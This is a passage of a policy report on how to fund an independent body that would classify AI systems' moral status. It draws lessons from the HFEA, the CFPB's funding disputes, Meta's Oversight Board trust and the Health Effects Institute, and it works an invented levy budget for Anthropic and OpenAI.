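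Recognition was probably easier to achieve because it did not ban common ways of catching or killing the animals, which gave fishing companies and restaurants less reason to fight it. The Countryside Alliance's chief executive accepted in principle that the law should include any animal for which there was enough evidence. The case shows that a government can pay for an honest review and accept its result, but it is weak evidence that the review would have survived opposition from an industry with a lot to lose.

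Under the tier scheme, by contrast, duties follow automatically from a classification, so a developer would put all its pressure on the assessors. Britain's two-step method moves much of that pressure to the later decision about duties, which makes the scientific work easier to fund and protect, but the second step may never come. A legislature could combine the two approaches by immediately attaching a few modest duties to each classification, such as keeping a copy of the system, and setting a deadline for ministers to decide on the rest.

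Britain also has no regular process for deciding when new evidence should lead to another review. The open letter asks for one, mainly because evidence about insects is growing. Without it, the next review depends on a department commissioning one. A status body funded one project at a time would have the same weakness, since its funder could avoid an unwelcome answer by not commissioning a review. Birch has since worked on AI as well, joining a working group on AI sentience in 2022, according to Edge of Sentience's *About Jonathan Birch*.

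### The embryo authority and its limits

Parliament created the HFEA through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Clinics need its licence to offer treatments such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. Scientists need its licence to create or use human embryos for research.

Parliament sets the basic limits on this research, and the HFEA decides whether to license each project within them. The Act forbids anyone to keep a research embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of an early structure, the primitive streak, if that comes sooner. Parliament divided the work similarly in 2015, when it voted to allow mitochondrial donation, a treatment that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. The HFEA then had to decide which clinics could offer it and for which patients.

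This division limits the damage that dependence on clinics could do. Even if clinics and laboratories controlled the HFEA, it could not license research on a 20-day-old embryo. They would have to persuade Parliament, in public, to change the law. However, the 14-day limit works partly because an embryo's age is easy to check. A legislature could forbid the deletion of Tier 4 systems just as firmly, but somebody would still have to judge which systems belonged in Tier 4, and that judgement would be easier to influence than a check of an embryo's age.

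### Fees from fertility clinics

Clinics pay the HFEA for licences and for each treatment they carry out, and the health department adds a smaller grant. Clinics often pass the treatment fee on to patients, so some of the money comes from the people regulation is meant to protect.

The treatment fee makes the HFEA's income rise and fall with the number of treatments. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinics paid £100 for each of 70,000 treatments and the government gave £1 million, for a total of £8 million. If treatments fell by a tenth, the regulator would lose £700,000, or almost 9 per cent of its income. Its inspectors would still have about as many clinics to visit, so it would have to raise the fee, use reserves or ask the government for more.

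A decision about one clinic would affect the regulator's income much less. If it closed a clinic that carried out 1,000 treatments a year, it would lose nothing in treatment fees if every patient went elsewhere in Britain, and £100,000, or 1.25 per cent of its income, if none did. The regulator therefore has a stronger financial incentive to favour growth in the whole industry, for instance by approving new treatments generously, than to protect individual clinics. A status body with only a few large payers would have more incentive to protect individual firms.

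There seems to be no study of whether these fees have influenced the HFEA's decisions. Kisin and Manela's method for American banks would not work here, because it depends on points where the rate changes, and the HFEA charges a flat fee per treatment. Comparing large clinics with small ones would also be unreliable, since large clinics have more staff to handle inspections and more experience of the rules. In spring 2020 the HFEA told clinics to suspend treatment because of Covid-19, even though this cut off much of its income. That is mildly reassuring, but a regulator might well accept a loss in a national emergency that it would resist in an ordinary year.

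Fee income did not protect the HFEA from politics, any more than the levy protected the American audit board. In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the HFEA and divide its work among other bodies, as part of a wider reduction in the number of public agencies, but it dropped the plan after a consultation. McCulloch told MPs that the government had downgraded the Farm Animal Welfare Council to a committee in 2011.

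The law gives the HFEA some protection from the industry by barring doctors and people who work with embryos from the chair and limiting their share of the other seats. Under the 2022 Act, the environment secretary decides all such matters for the Animal Sentience Committee. A status body could adopt the HFEA's rule by barring developers' current and recent employees from its chair, while still appointing some people who understand how the systems work.

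### How the two arrangements compare

| Question | Animal Sentience Committee | HFEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount? | Defra | The HFEA sets the fees with the government's approval; the health department sets the grant |
| Can a payer refuse or leave? | Defra must maintain the committee but has wide discretion over how much to spend | A clinic must pay to operate in Britain, though patients can go abroad |
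| Does income vary with decisions? | No direct link | It rises with the number of treatments |
| Who can cut the money, and how fast? | Defra, when it next sets its budgets | The government, by reducing the grant or blocking a fee rise; a fall in treatments also cuts income |
| What priorities come attached? | The committee chooses its subjects but cannot change the list of animals | Parliament sets the limits; the HFEA applies them |

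The Animal Sentience Committee has no financial reason to prefer one finding to another, but Defra, whose policies it often examines, can reduce its resources within a year. Publishing the committee's budget and spending separately from Defra's would at least make a cut visible. A sum fixed for several years outside the annual budget would protect it better. The simplest remedy for the HFEA's reliance on treatment numbers would be to set the total fees for the year first, as the American drug and audit regulators do, and divide them among clinics according to the treatments each carried out the year before.

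## Money secured in advance: a public bureau, a company trust and a shared fund

Defra can shrink the Animal Sentience Committee the next time it sets its budgets. Three other organisations have funding arrangements meant to protect them from such yearly decisions. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from the central bank. Meta's Oversight Board is funded by a trust that the company cannot revoke. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both a regulator and the regulated industry, so that neither controls the whole budget.

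### How the CFPB draws on the Federal Reserve

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other financial products that households use. On paper the bureau belongs to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), but the Fed has no control over it. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" and asks for it. The Fed must then pay, up to a yearly cap. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) sets out the original formula, which applied from fiscal 2013:

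Cap = 12% × $4.98 billion × growth in employment costs since 2013

The $4.98 billion is what the Fed spent on its own operations in 2009. That figure is fixed, so the Fed cannot lower the bureau's cap by cutting its own costs. The last term follows the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. The cap started at $598 million and had reached $785 million by fiscal 2024.

Other financial regulators funded outside the yearly budget mostly charge the firms they supervise. The CFPB doesn't, so no bank can reduce its income by switching to another regulator, as Countrywide did when it left its old supervisor. The bureau also can't pay its staff out of the fines it collects. Those go into a separate fund, mainly for victims, which received $1.7 billion from Wells Fargo in fiscal 2023. A status body with the power to fine developers would need the same separation, or it would profit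 from finding violations.

The public still pays for the bureau. The Fed normally hands its profits to the Treasury, so a dollar that goes to the bureau costs taxpayers a dollar, as an appropriation would. The main difference is that an appropriation lapses unless Congress passes a new law, while the bureau's cap stays in force until Congress changes it.

### The Supreme Court's ruling and the smaller cap

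A trade association of payday lenders challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that it broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. The majority held that an appropriation is simply a law that allows spending from a stated source for stated purposes, and that the 2010 act is such a law even though Congress doesn't vote on the sum every year.

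The ruling left Congress free to change the terms, and about a year later the One Big Beautiful Bill Act lowered the percentage in the formula from 12 to 6.5. The cap for fiscal 2025 fell from $823 million to $446 million. This was a real cut, because the bureau had requested $729 million the year before. By the time the act passed, the bureau had already drawn $494 million, $48 million more than the new cap allowed.

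Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero. The Byrd Rule blocked that, as it blocked the plan to abolish the audit regulator, but the cut to 6.5 per cent passed by a simple majority. It is therefore harder to close a body with a standing source of money than to halve its funding. The cut was also easy to write because the formula was in law and Congress had to change only one number.

### A director who declined to ask

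The 2010 act obliges the Fed to pay what the director requests. Its designers evidently expected directors to want money.

Mick Mulvaney, an acting director during President Trump's first term, showed the gap in that design in January 2018, when he requested no money for one quarter and spent the bureau's savings instead. Those savings fell by about $120 million over the year. The bureau resumed its requests the next quarter, and there were few other consequences.

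Russ Vought went much further. Trump dismissed the bureau's director in February 2025 and then put Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, in charge. On 8 February Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the coming quarter because its reserves were "excessive". The CFPB's official log, *Funds transfer requests*, lists no further letter to the Fed until 9 January 2026.

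| Quarter | Requested from the Fed |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $248.9m |
| January to March 2025 | about $245m |
| April to June 2025 | $0 |
| July to September 2025 | $0 |
| October to December 2025 | $0 |
| January to March 2026 | $145m |
| April to June 2026 | $75.8m |
| July to September 2026 | $51.7m |

Senate Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. According to Banking Dive, the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, defended the request for $0 and accused the GAO of "weaponizing" the law on withheld funds. Paoletta later succeeded Vought as acting director.

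Vought justified not requesting more money by pointing to the hundreds of millions the bureau held in reserve. But the reserve also kept the bureau running while its defenders went to court. The balance fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September, and the government expected it to run out early in 2026. On 30 December, a judge ordered the bureau to request more money. If the reserve had been half as large, it would probably have run out before the ruling.

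### Did the Fed have any earnings?

By autumn 2025 the government had a stronger argument than the size of the reserve. Under the act, the bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", and the Fed had been losing money since September 2022 because it was paying more interest than it received.

Suppose the Fed takes in $150 billion in a year and has costs of $200 billion. If "earnings" means revenue, the bureau can draw a few hundred million dollars from the $150 billion. If it means profit, the bureau can draw nothing, because the Fed has lost $50 billion.

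A payday lender, Ace Cash Express, had already used the second reading to fight the bureau's case against it, which the bureau dropped in April 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal district court clarifies CFPB injunction, rejects OLC funding theory* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the government, adopted the same reading on 7 November. Vought then wrote to the president and to Congress's appropriators that the bureau could not lawfully ask the Fed for money. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, he did not ask Congress for money either.

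Judge Amy Berman Jackson, in Washington, rejected the theory in a case brought by the bureau's staff union. She had already ordered the government not to dismantle the bureau, and she ruled that refusing to seek funds violated that order. She read the Fed's earnings as "everything the Federal Reserve earns". American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reports that she made clear Vought could face penalties for contempt. Ten days later he requested $145 million.

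Two more judges reached the same result. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila, in California, ruled for three community groups. Two of his reasons, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026), were that the bureau's director has no authority to tell the central bank how to calculate its earnings, and that a bureau funded only from profits would tend to lose its money during economic upheavals, when consumers most need protection. In September a judge in Oregon ruled for a group of state attorneys general and held that the refusal to ask for funds had violated the separation of powers. The government can still appeal that decision, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*, a statement from one of the winning parties.

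The government's reading has some basis, because a company's "earnings" usually means its profits, though a worker's usually means everything the worker is paid. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that Jackson's reading also creates a serious problem under the constitutional rule on appropriations. But the Fed kept paying the bureau for more than two years while the Fed was making losses. Davila's point about upheavals is also hard to answer, because Congress is unlikely to have wanted a consumer regulator that closes whenever interest rates rise sharply. The question is less urgent now that the Fed has returned to profit.

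Congress could have prevented the dispute by using the word "revenue". A law that gives a status body a share of some public income should specify whether that means income before or after costs, and what happens in a year with no such income.

### Where the bureau's funding stands in late 2026

The courts have required the bureau's leaders to request money but have not set the amount. Davila's order tells them to request whatever the director determines to be reasonably necessary, and it sets no end date. The amounts requested have fallen by almost two-thirds since January. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, a July letter requesting $51.7 million, Vought (2026) wrote that the bureau could do its work with "a significantly smaller budget" and that he had chosen the figure to comply with the court. Jones (2026), the Fed's chief financial officer, confirmed that the Fed paid three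 days later.

The four quarters of fiscal 2026 total $272.5 million. That is 58 per cent of the year's cap of about $467 million, and 37 per cent of what the bureau requested in fiscal 2024. Congress lowered the cap, but much of the fall came from the bureau's own leaders staying well below it.

The workforce also shrank, from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. An appeals court upheld Jackson's order in June, blocking the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the staff, Berry (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. The government also planned to lay off about half of the remaining staff, and the appeals court left that plan for Jackson to review first, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

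By September the administration had softened its position. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* calls the funding cutoff a "now-suspended policy". The administration had also paused its plans for mass dismissals so that Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could decide whether to pursue them. The bureau takes no money from banks, but a president can still appoint a banker to run it. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports Democrats' objection that Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One, was too close to the industry. A Senate committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September.

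### What a status body could change

A few changes to the CFPB's design would have made it much harder to deprive of money. The law could have required the Fed to pay, say, 80 per cent of the cap each quarter without a request. A director could then have left the money unspent but could not have stopped the payments, and the unspent money would have been available to a successor. The director could still have requested the remaining 20 per cent when the work justified it.

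The law could also give the decision to several people with staggered terms. The CFPB has a single director, so one dismissal and one appointment were enough to stop the requests. Replacing a majority of a five-member board would take longer if its members left one at a time. But the SEC quickly replaced the audit board's members, which shows that staggered terms do little if somebody can remove members early.

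Someone must also be able to sue to enforce the funding rules. The bureau survived because its staff, community groups and state governments each had something to lose and had lawyers. If a hostile head of a status body declined to ask for money, the AI systems that lost protection could not sue, and developers would not want to. A legislature could give the right to sue to specific people, such as the body's employees or the advocate who argues for higher classifications in disputed cases.

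None of this would force a hostile leader to do the work. A director can accept a full budget and open no investigations.

### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals about its decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and Instagram. The board's decisions about particular posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. Meta pays all the costs of the board that reviews it, which would normally be the worst funding arrangement.

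Meta tried to reduce the problem by paying through an irrevocable trust, from which it cannot take money back. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust started with $130 million for six years, or about $22 million a year. Meta announced another $150 million in July 2022 and has added money periodically since.

The trust also separates Meta from the people who judge it. A company owned by the trust, not by Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends one. Accenture's assessors have no such protection, because Anthropic deals directly with their employer.

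But "irrevocable" describes only the money already paid. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies wholly on Meta to keep the trust supplied. A donor that cannot take back last year's gift can still decide not to make next year's, and the power this gives it depends on how long the balance will last:

Years of cover = money in the trust ÷ yearly spending

Suppose a trust holds $150 million and its board spends $30 million a year. With five years of funding in hand, the board has little immediate reason to fear that the donor will stop paying, and most of its members may have left before the money runs out. If the donor adds nothing for four years, only one year of funding remains, and the board is about as exposed as an agency waiting for its next appropriation, even though the trust deed has not changed. Members who hope for renewal therefore have most reason to please the donor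 near the end of each funding period.

The board prepared to cut jobs in spring 2024, less than two years after Meta announced the $150 million. Money promised for several years evidently did not secure the staff's jobs, though this doesn't show that Meta was punishing the board.

The board has publicly criticised Meta, its only funder. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board said that Meta had announced these changes hastily. The trust may well have helped the board to speak freely, but Meta had already made the changes without the board. A company can leave a reviewer's funding intact and still make important decisions without consulting it. An AI developer could likewise fund a status body generously but send it only systems that nobody thinks are conscious. Only a law, or a contract that the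 developer cannot end, would give the body the right to choose what it examines.

A developer could make good use of a trust by promising money on a rolling basis. Each year it would pay in the money for the fifth year ahead, so that the trust always held about five years' costs. If the developer stopped paying, the body would still have funding for about five years, and the missed payment would be public at once. An endowment whose returns covered the body's budget would remove the need for renewal, but at a spending rate of 4 per cent it would have to hold 25 times that yearly budget.

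### Two opposed sponsors at the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, pays for research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's vehicle makers fund the institute, usually in about equal shares. The EPA sets limits on pollution and the vehicle makers pay to meet them, so the sponsors often hope for different results. But both have reason to want research that the other will accept, because a study that only one side trusts is of little use when a new limit is challenged in court.

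The institute keeps sponsors out of its scientific decisions by dividing the work between two committees. The Research Committee chooses and oversees studies. The Review Committee takes no part in that and judges the finished work. The institute publishes the Review Committee's commentary alongside the scientists' report. Kalkar and colleagues stress that the committees work independently of each other and of the sponsors.

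The second kind of independence matters even when no sponsor applies pressure, because a committee that has spent four years and a large sum on a study has a reason to think well of it. Reviewers who did not choose the study can say that it failed. A status body could likewise have one panel choose the tests for a system and another judge what the results justify, with neither reporting to whoever raises the money.

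### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came from a study it had not commissioned. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed about 8,100 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26 per cent higher than in the least polluted one. They found that deaths were most strongly associated with fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel.

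The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one using American Cancer Society data, when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. The limits would be expensive to meet, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard team had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it gave HEI access to the data to let an outside team check the work.

HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, under an expert panel set up for the purpose. The team first audited the original records and repeated the calculations. It found few errors, and its estimate of the difference in death rates was 28 per cent, close to Harvard's 26. It then tried other statistical models and added possible explanations that the Harvard team had not considered. The association largely remained. HEI published the results in 2000.

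Some of the results may have been unwelcome to the EPA. The extra risk appeared mainly among people with less education, and the team could not fully explain why. In the Cancer Society data, deaths were associated with sulphur dioxide as well as with fine particles, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to particles alone.

The main finding alone is weak evidence of independence. It supported the EPA, which provides about half the funding, so a body that did whatever the EPA wanted would have reported the same thing. But it also went against the interests of the vehicle makers, who provide the other half, and the report included the complications that helped their side. The way the team worked is better evidence, because critics could see which models it had tried and argue about them.

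A status body could arrange reanalyses of this kind. An outside team could examine a developer's unreleased model under restrictions similar to those for confidential health records, which raise some of the same difficulties. Funding for these checks should not depend on the people whose work is being checked. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of a pooled fund for repeating evaluations, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto the repeats.

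The check would settle less about an AI system. Krewski's team could confirm who had died and when. A second team could confirm that the system gave certain answers or had a certain internal structure, but would still have to decide whether those were signs of consciousness.

HEI's balance also depends on its sponsors wanting different things. If developers and a state such as Ohio or Tennessee each paid half of a status body's budget, both might prefer low classifications, the developers because of the cost and the legislature because of its declared views. The second sponsor would then add little protection. A foundation concerned with AI welfare might be a better partner for developers, provided its money didn't come from developers' employees, as much of Transluce's does.

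### Who can end the money, and how quickly

| | Who can end it | How quickly | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Congress, by changing the law; the director, by not asking | The director can stop it from the next quarter; Congress needs a new law | The reserve |
| Oversight Board | Meta, by adding nothing more | When the trust runs out, which may take years | All the money already in the trust |
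| Health Effects Institute | Congress or the EPA for the public share; vehicle makers for theirs | When either side's next payment is due | The other side's share |

The CFPB has the strongest legal claim to money of the three, yet it lost its income fastest. Vought could cut that income off within days of taking charge because the bureau only had a right to request money that somebody else held. Meta has no legal duty to add anything to the Oversight Board's trust, but it can't cut the board off in the same way because the trustees already hold the money.

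HEI can lose money almost as quickly as the CFPB, but no single decision can take all of it. If either the EPA or the vehicle makers stopped paying, the institute would lose about half its income. It probably would not survive long on the other half, because vehicle makers would get less from research that the regulator no longer sponsored, and the EPA would be accused of buying its own evidence if it were the only funder.

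A legislature could combine public money with a trust by having the treasury, or a levy on developers, pay automatically into a fund that independent trustees already control. If the fund had to hold five years' costs, a hostile government could pass a law to stop the payments, but in most countries the money would last until after the next election. The government could also try to seize the balance. A trust protects money more reliably from its donor than from a legislature that can rewrite trust law, so a publicly funded status body's money would be safer if a legal entity outside the government owned the fund from the start.

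## A worked budget for an AI status body

Two papers from autumn 2026 propose ways to pool money for AI oversight in enough detail to test with numbers. The November paper by Kalkar and colleagues covers organisations that check whether AI systems meet safety and other requirements. *Who Can Say No?*, an October paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), is about who has the power to stop a dangerous decision at an AI company. A status body could use most of their funding rules, although neither paper deals with moral status.

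### Two proposals for pooling the money

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels companies to pay into a fund. A separate administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and outsiders would audit its accounts every year.

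Companies would pay in advance, and the law would set out beforehand how to refill the reserve, what to do with unspent money and what happens if the fund becomes insolvent. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A status body would need both bans, because paying assessors a bonus for each sign of consciousness, or for finding none, would bias them.

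Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller body of five to seven members. AI companies would state publicly who can stop a dangerous decision, and the body would judge whether each answer was specific enough to check. AI companies and asset owners, such as pension funds, would fund the body through a pooled account run by an independent administrator. No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of the money. The body would publish its first judgement only after contributors had committed two years' funding.

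That sequence is sensible, because contributors would decide how much to give before they knew how the body would treat them. But after the two years, the body would need its contributors to renew, much as Meta's Oversight Board needs Meta to top up its trust. The proposal calls the payment a levy, although only companies that chose to take part would owe it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an unwelcome order could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. They would start with a contract and expect a law to follow.

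New York's safety law, the RAISE Act, has already made payment a condition of operating for AI developers. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share" (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A status body could copy the ban on operating, which would be a stronger threat to a company that owed tens of millions than the act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

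### The example

Kalkar and colleagues divide their fund into five accounts but suggest no amounts, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose an American status body costs $60 million a year and holds another $60 million in reserve. Its annual budget would be about a sixth of the US audit regulator's for 2026.

| Account | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Classifying 60 systems, at $600,000 each | $36m |
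| Repeat assessments, incidents and disputed cases | $9m |
| Better tests and training for assessors | $6m |
| Publishing results | $2m |
| Administration, lawyers and appeals | $7m |
| **Total** | **$60m** |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026) and OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Multiplying by four gives yearly revenues of $68 billion and $40 billion, or $108 billion in total.

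Levy rate = $60 million ÷ $108 billion = 0.056%

Anthropic's bill = $60 million × 68 ÷ 108 = $37.8 million (63%)

OpenAI's bill = $60 million × 40 ÷ 108 = $22.2 million (37%)

Both companies could easily afford the levy, which takes less than six cents from every $100 of revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, sixteen times its yearly bill in the example. A developer that refused to pay would therefore probably be objecting to the body's decisions rather than the expense.

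The body would also have to fund its reserve. Collecting it all at once would double the levy in the first year, to 0.11 per cent of revenue. Spreading it over five years would keep the levy to $72 million a year, but would leave only $12 million in the reserve after the first year. If Anthropic then stopped paying, the body would run out of money in a little over four months. A new body is likely to make its most disputed decisions early, when it sets its thresholds, so the law should require developers to fill the reserve before the first classification.

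### How long the reserve would last

The time the body has to find other money depends on how much income it loses:

Months of cover = 12 × reserve ÷ income lost per year

The calculation assumes that the body keeps spending $60 million a year, that nobody makes up the shortfall and that the reserve earns no interest. The table shows the results for five ways of raising the same budget.

| Source of money | What goes wrong | Income lost per year | Reserve lasts |
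|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classifications at $1m each | The number falls by a third | $20m | 36 months |
| Levy on two developers | Anthropic withholds its share | $37.8m | 19 months |
| | OpenAI withholds its share | $22.2m | 32 months |
| Appropriation | The legislature grants nothing | $60m | 12 months |
| Half levy, half appropriation | Anthropic withholds its share | $18.9m | 38 months |
| | The legislature grants nothing | $30m | 24 months |
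| Endowment of $1.5bn | Its investments lose 30% of their value | $18m | 40 months |

These shocks are not equally likely or severe, so the last column is not a ranking of the models. User fees do well partly because the example cuts them by only a third. If developers submitted nothing, the reserve would last 12 months, the same as it would without an appropriation. A fall of a third is severe but believable, since the FDA's income from application fees fell 25 per cent short of its plan in fiscal 2024.

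The 36-month estimate also depends on the body keeping all its staff. If it saved the full $600,000 on each of the 20 missing classifications, it would lose only $8 million a year and the reserve would last seven and a half years. But it would have to dismiss specialists it might need again when the work returned.

A developer that withholds a compulsory levy still owes the money, so the 19 months are mainly the time the body has to win in court. The US consumer finance bureau went without new money for about nine months before a judge ordered its leaders to request some, so 19 months would have been enough for that dispute. The law could also make OpenAI cover Anthropic's share in the meantime, since the whole $60 million would be only 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. But OpenAI's bill would rise by 170 per cent because a rival had refused to pay, and OpenAI would surely contest the increase.

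Legislatures rarely cut a budget to zero. A 25% cut would leave a body funded by appropriation $15 million short each year, and the reserve would cover that gap for four years. But lawmakers can also block a body from spending its savings, as happened with part of the FDA's balance. If they froze a quarter of the status body's reserve, the rest would cover nine months of its full budget instead of 12.

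Splitting the budget between a levy and public money gives the body more time to respond if either payer stops paying. If both stopped at once, it would have less than 15 months. It would also lose most of the benefit if the law let it collect the levy only while public money continued, as the FDA's trigger does for drug fees. Losing the appropriation would then end the levy too, and the 24 months would fall to 12.

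### The price of an endowment

At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, the body would need an endowment of:

$60 million ÷ 0.04 = $1.5 billion

That sum is large for a charity but modest for a leading developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and recorded $2 billion in charges for an employee donation-matching programme in a single quarter. One developer could pay for the whole endowment, and once it had given up control of the money, it would have no later payment to withhold.

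With inflation at 3 per cent, the investments would have to return about 7 per cent a year, rather than 4, to keep both the spending and the capital steady in real terms. An endowment also wouldn't grow with the workload. If the number of systems doubled and costs doubled with it, the body would need another $1.5 billion.

A developer might prefer to donate its own shares, but keeping them would be a serious mistake. Suppose the whole endowment were in Anthropic shares, and the body placed Anthropic's main model in a tier that forbade the company to delete it. If the share price fell by 10 per cent in response, the endowment would lose $150 million, or two and a half years' budget. The body would have a larger financial stake in that decision than under any of the other arrangements. Its trustees should sell donated shares in AI companies at once and avoid buying others.

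### When the body earns a fee for each classification

With a fee of $1 million per classification, the body gains financially from finding more systems to classify, even though the developer pays the same whatever the answer. Each classification costs the body only $600,000 directly, and the other $400,000 helps to pay for its other expenses.

A body paid per classification could often raise its own income by deciding what counts as a new system. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together release 20 models a year and update each one twice. At $1 million per classification, the body earns $60 million if every update counts as a new system and $20 million if updates don't count. Kalkar and colleagues recommend reassessing a language model whenever its developer deploys an updated version, because an old finding may no longer apply. Their reason is sound, but the rule would triple the body's income.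 Developers could accuse the body of inventing work, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were right.

The fee can also push the body towards leniency. If developers choose which systems to submit, a high classification may discourage them from submitting others. If one Tier 3 decision led a developer to submit six fewer systems the next year, the body would lose $6 million, a tenth of its income, whereas a Tier 2 decision would have cost it nothing. Compulsory submission would remove most of this pressure but make the first problem worse, because the body's rule on updates would then determine how many bills it could send.

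A levy with a fixed total removes both, because the body receives $60 million whether it classifies 40 systems or 80. One developer could still create far more work than another, so Kalkar and colleagues would take expected workload into account when setting each company's fee in advance. A status body could split $48 million among developers by revenue and $12 million by the number of systems each expected to submit. If OpenAI planned 40 submissions and Anthropic 20, OpenAI would pay $25.8 million and Anthropic $34.2 million.

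Fixed income also creates a temptation, though a weaker one, to do less work for the same money. For example, the body could decide that updates never require a new assessment and still receive its $60 million. The yearly budget review should therefore compare the number of systems classified with the number that developers released, and the law should specify which updates require a new assessment.

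### Which revenue counts?

The body may not be able to simply look up a company's revenue, since several figures for OpenAI circulated within a few months. News organisations widely reported annualised revenue of $70 billion in September, and Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion in October. Annualised revenue is sales from a shorter period projected over a year.

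The gap came from sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an Anthropic model, Anthropic may record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. People had raised OpenAI's figure to $70 billion so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Mills explains that both methods comply with American accounting rules, and that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

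The choice of figure changes both bills. The table keeps Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion throughout.

| Revenue used for OpenAI | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
| $40bn (third quarter times four) | $22.2m | $37.8m |
| $50bn (annualised, OpenAI's method) | $25.4m | $34.6m |
| $70bn (annualised, Anthropic's method) | $30.4m | $29.6m |

With the highest figure, OpenAI becomes the larger payer. This is unfair to it, because the calculation compares a projection from its recent sales with Anthropic's average for a quarter. Raising OpenAI's $40 billion by the same 40 per cent, to $56 billion, isolates the effect of the accounting method. OpenAI would then pay $27.1 million, so the method alone moves almost $5 million a year from one company's bill to the other's.

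A developer could exploit a loose definition of revenue by rewriting its contracts so that a partner appeared to be the seller. The same sale could also be charged twice. If the cloud provider kept $30 of a $100 sale and also owed the levy, Anthropic's method would count $130 of revenue. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by basing the levy on what final customers pay for AI services, counting each sale once, and stating whether the developer or the seller owes the levy.

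It must also say which period counts. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's was roughly $3.4 billion, inferred from a Straits Times report that it almost tripled over the following year. On these figures Anthropic would have paid about 29 per cent of the levy, less than half its present share. Growth this fast is also a strong reason to fix the total rather than the rate. A year ago, raising $60 million would have required a rate of about 0.31 per cent. The same rate would now bring in almost $340 million, and a slump could reduce that just as suddenly.

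Profit would be a much worse base for a levy. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to Nolan. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares, but it was profitable on an adjusted measure that leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges. A levy on operating profit would have raised nothing that quarter from Anthropic, the larger payer, and would have given the companies a strong incentive to keep their reported operating profits low.

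Anthropic's figures come from a filing with the market regulator. OpenAI's come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cites a person familiar with the matter on what the company told investors. A public body can't bill a company based on an unnamed source's account. The law would have to require audited figures from private companies too, and make them pay an estimated amount while any dispute continued.

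### More payers and a cap on each share

Adding small developers to the levy hardly helps because, as with an auditor's clients, the size of the largest payer matters far more than the number of payers. If ten more companies joined, each with revenue of $500 million (New York's threshold), they would each owe about $265,000. Anthropic would still pay 60 per cent, and without its payments the reserve would last 20 months instead of 19.

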